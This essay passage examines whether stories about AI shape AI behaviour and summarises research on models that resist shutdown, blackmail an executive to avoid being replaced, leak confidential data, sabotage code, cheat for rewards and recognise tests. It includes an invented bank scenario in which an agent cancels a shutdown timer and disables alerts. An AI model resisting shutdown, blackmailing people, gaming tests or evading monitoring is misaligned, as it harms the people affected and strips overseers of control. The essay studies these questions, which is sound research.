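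The 2024 exercise showed a problem that would be easy to miss in a general plan. Participants wanted more information about the asteroid as soon as possible, but they doubted that anyone would pay to get it until the danger was clearer. Afterwards, 91% of those who filled in a feedback form said they felt better prepared. The form measured their confidence, which Tetlock's experts also had, so it doesn't show that they were better prepared.

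In asteroid-impact exercises, the invented part is easy to identify. Organisers make up the asteroid, and its path then follows from the law of gravity. They give uncertain properties, such as its size, as ranges. The exercises are labelled as fictional, but people sometimes leave that out when they repeat the story. After people mistook the 2024 exercise for a real announcement, Live Science had to explain that NASA hadn't warned of a strike in 2038.

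### An agent that resists shutdown, as a storyline

A writer could apply these methods to a paragraph about AI. Here is an invented one, in the usual style:

> In March 2028, the AI that runs a bank's computers detects that engineers are about to shut it down. To prevent this, it copies itself to servers overseas, locks the engineers out and starts moving customers' money. By noon, the engineers can no longer shut it down.

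A reader can't tell which parts of this have any support. In the version below, "known" marks what somebody has observed, "assumed" marks what might be false at a real bank, and "invented" marks what the writer could change without affecting the rest.

> A bank uses an AI agent to move its records to a new computer system (invented). The bank has told the agent to finish the job but hasn't told it to allow a shutdown (assumed). The agent can change the timer that would switch it off (assumed). Halfway through, an engineer notices an error and sets the timer for noon (invented). In one experiment, three highly capable models that had been told to finish a set of problems got around a shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs (known). If this agent does the same (assumed), it cancels the timer and goes on copying the error. In 2026 an OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security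 team (known). If this agent does that too (assumed), nobody notices until customers complain. If the engineers can cut off the agent's access from a separate system, they stop it and restore the records; otherwise, they have to shut down the bank's servers as well.

This version leaves out the date, the escape overseas and the stolen money because nothing else in the story depended on them. It also leaves out the wish to survive, which the agent might have but the events don't require. The last two sentences describe two futures, as a scenario planner would, that differ in a decision the bank can make in advance.

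The storyline is still weaker than the Swiss one, which relies on the physical link between warmer air and heavier rain. No law links one model's behaviour in a test to a different model's behaviour in a bank. Predicting the second from the first is therefore the largest assumption in the paragraph, and labelling it as an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on instructions alone, because one of the three models usually resisted even after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

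The labels give the bank a list of things to find out:

| Assumption | How the bank could check it |
|---|---|
| The agent has no instruction to allow a shutdown | Read its instructions |
| The agent can change the timer | Try to change it from the agent's account |
| The agent would resist, as the models in the test did | Rehearse a shutdown on a copy of the system |
| The agent can switch off the alerts | Try to switch them off from the agent's account |

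The rehearsal is the least reliable of these checks, because an agent that allows one shutdown may resist the next. The timer is simpler, because the bank can move it to a system that the agent can't reach. The bank doesn't need to know how likely the story is to do this.

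## Whether AI systems learn from stories about AI

Stories about AI may change how AI systems behave, because language models learn from a huge collection of human writing that includes plot summaries of *The Terminator*, discussions of HAL and decades of argument about whether machines will turn on people. This distinguishes AI from an asteroid, whose path doesn't depend on what people write about it. The stories also complicate the evidence, because a model that resists shutdown in a test may be reproducing text from its training data.

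### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI* (2025) that if developers train a powerful model to predict blog posts saying that powerful models will have bad goals, the model becomes more likely to adopt such goals. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

The proposed mechanism begins in pretraining, when a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. To do this well, it has to learn how different characters behave, including what a fictional ship's computer does when the crew discuss switching it off. In post-training, developers teach the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

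A model can apply a description of a chatbot to itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model that researchers trained on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined the two facts and answered in German.

Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour that researchers find closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, but they may also simply have been correct, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for.

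### Changing what a model reads

To test the idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, including anything that mentioned villains like HAL. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

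The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often it chose the misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. (That question came from a passage about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.)

| What the model read | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
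|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but the evidence that villains make models misaligned is weaker than the study's subtitle, "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment", suggests. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the extra documents about bad AIs moved the model from slightly better than guessing to no better than guessing. They had no effect on the other scenarios. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter took out news and research as well as fiction, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the stories. Tice and colleagues could also afford to train only one model of each kind.

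They then gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove.

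OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging follow-up. The company trained a more capable model, similar to its o4-mini, on 230,000 of the same documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the original multiple-choice questions, the version trained on documents about good AIs still did best and the version trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, though the gaps were smaller. The differences disappeared in tests where the models had to carry out tasks. In conversations, both versions did at least as well as one trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AIs in them behave well.

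The follow-up shows that a large change in answers to a questionnaire may not carry over to a capable model's actions. It doesn't refute Turner's hypothesis, because OpenAI added the documents after pretraining, when all its models had already been trained on the internet's stories about AI.

The documents in both experiments mixed science fiction with invented papers and news articles. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested stories alone, none of which contained an AI. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. After training on the harmless stories alone, it gave rude users harmful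 advice only 0.9% of the time.

The model also learned more from characters who resembled it. In another set of stories, helpful characters talked about bees when somebody told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. If pretraining works the same way, HAL, who is courteous and good at his job, would be a worse influence than the Terminator, and a treacherous human secretary might be a worse influence than either. But training on 6,000 similar stories at the end is very different from training on a few novels scattered through the internet.

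### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known test of this kind of misbehaviour. Researchers had 16 models play "Alex", an AI that handled email at an invented company and, in the main version, had the goal of serving American interests. Alex read that an executive named Kyle Johnson would wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it with a system that had different goals. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers also closed off the alternatives by making the chief executive unreachable on a plane and having colleagues already fail to change Kyle's mind.

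Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick never did. Many models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of it using tools to act for itself. In the blackmail test, it treated the emails as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It had "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In a similar test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits the idea that it was playing a character other than the one Anthropic had trained.

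Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

That result shows that good stories can reduce misbehaviour, but not that bad stories caused it. The same researchers reduced misbehaviour in such tests to about 1% with training data made up only of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, with no stories about AIs in trouble. To establish the cause, they would have had to train Claude again without the science fiction.

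Anthropic's explanation became less cautious as it reached the public. In January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the idea as one of several possibilities in an essay quoted in *soup of numbers and operations*. By May, according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company said the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of the Euronews report by Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, left out the gap in safety training.

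"Internet text" also covers much more than fiction. Transformer reports an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4. During training, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own experiments, probably because it had been trained on the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. So a model can imitate a deceptive AI from a research paper that warns about deception, just as it can imitate one from a film.

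### "It's only acting out a plot"

A sceptic can argue that the blackmail experiment reflects the conventions of thrillers and so reveals nothing about what an AI wants. An affair, a deadline and an unreachable boss are details a novelist would use to set up blackmail. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall must eventually go off. Its researchers also repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. A system trained to continue text might well continue this story with blackmail, whatever its aims, if it has any.

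The objection applies beyond this one test. For decades people wrote that machines would resist being shut down, and models were then trained on that writing. If researchers put a model in a scene from such a story and it resists being shut down, the result can't count as independent confirmation that the writers were right.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that models work out for themselves that they should avoid shutdown. If they do, you expect blackmail in a test like this 90% of the time. If they don't, and they have never read a story about AI, you expect it 10% of the time. Seeing blackmail should then raise your estimate from 30% to 79%. But if models that don't work it out have read such stories and would copy the plot 70% of the time, your estimate should rise only to 36%.

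The usual reply is that the victim suffers either way. As The Next Web (2026) put it, "The output is the same. The cost is the same." An AI with access to a company's real email could indeed ruin someone's life while playing a part, and a company that gives it that access should care. But this danger doesn't make the experiment evidence for instrumental convergence. If the AI is imitating thrillers, we should also expect the behaviour less often in real offices, because most of them don't resemble thrillers.

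Other parts of the experiment make simple plot-copying less likely. When the researchers removed both the threat to Alex and its disagreement with the company, no model blackmailed anyone, even though the model still had compromising information. A sceptic could answer that stories about blackmail also need a motive, so a model copying their plots might not blackmail anyone without one.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if the model had been knowingly playing along with an exercise. But a model playing a character in a thriller could also write that the situation was real, because the character would believe it. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may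 not reflect what produced its behaviour.

In a different scenario, the company guaranteed that Alex would not be shut down, but its new direction conflicted with Alex's goal. All 16 models leaked confidential blueprints to a rival, at rates from 4% to 100%. So the harmful behaviour didn't depend on the familiar plot of a machine resisting shutdown, although corporate espionage also appears in fiction.

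The stronger evidence comes from misbehaviour that looks less like a film plot. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test, and a training process that rewards high scores can encourage that without any influence from fiction. Tice and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which found that a model that learns to cheat for rewards in realistic training can become more broadly misaligned. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their stories and documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged it.

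All these models were also trained on stories about AI, so none of this evidence completely rules out fiction as a cause. The two causes may also work together. A model rewarded for cheating might learn that it is the kind of AI that cheats, and then act as such AIs do in its training text. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that removing text about AI could make some of these effects worse, because what a model learns from a reward depends on how it interprets the rewarded action.

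The blackmail result is therefore good evidence that the safety training of 2025 had a dangerous gap, but weak evidence about what goals a machine would have without training on stories like HAL's. Russell's argument about the coffee robot doesn't depend on the experiment, because it follows from the robot's rewards. According to one reply to Turner's essay, a much more capable system would probably discover strategies like blackmail itself. If so, cleaning up the stories in training data would help most with the models of the next few years.

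### Fewer stories, different stories or filtered ones

Turner doesn't conclude that writers should stop describing hostile AI. He added a note to his essay saying that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship wouldn't make a difference among the trillions of other tokens that models are trained on.

The results of the experiment by Tice and colleagues support him. They added about 5 billion tokens of text about bad AIs in pretraining, equivalent to some 38,000 novels of 100,000 words (roughly 130,000 tokens) each. Many of the documents described the same situations as the test. This raised the rate of misaligned answers by six percentage points, and the effect didn't persist after post-training. One more novel, or one more *AI 2027*, would have no measurable effect. *2001* is already in the training data. If warnings about AI do turn out to be a hazard for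 models, people will need to discuss that in public too.

Writing different stories looks more promising, but AI companies are better placed to do it than novelists. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories in which AIs handled difficult conversations calmly and the narrator explained their reasons. Adding these to their other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though they aren't sure which feature of the stories mattered. Tice and colleagues had much less success when they added AI characters to old novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Documents about how an AI should act in specific high-stakes situations worked far better, perhaps because they resembled the test questions. Publishing large numbers of cheerful robot stories online may therefore have very little effect.

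On present evidence, removing every story about dangerous AI from the training data would be a mistake. Filtering helped the small model less than adding good examples did, and doing both helped about as much as adding the examples alone. A model with no knowledge of misalignment would also be less useful to researchers trying to prevent it. Developers could instead label such stories as examples of bad behaviour, another option Transformer describes.

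The case for filtering is much stronger for text that explains how researchers test and monitor models. Alek Westover of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argues that a model without this information would have to work out for itself how to evade security measures, and would be more likely to make a noticeable mistake. Filtering would also make tests harder for models to recognize. Redwood found that Claude Sonnet 4 identified some evaluations as tests less than 10% of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 80% of the time, probably because it had seen similar tests in training. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail experiment. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, the later model that Anthropic had trained on broader material.
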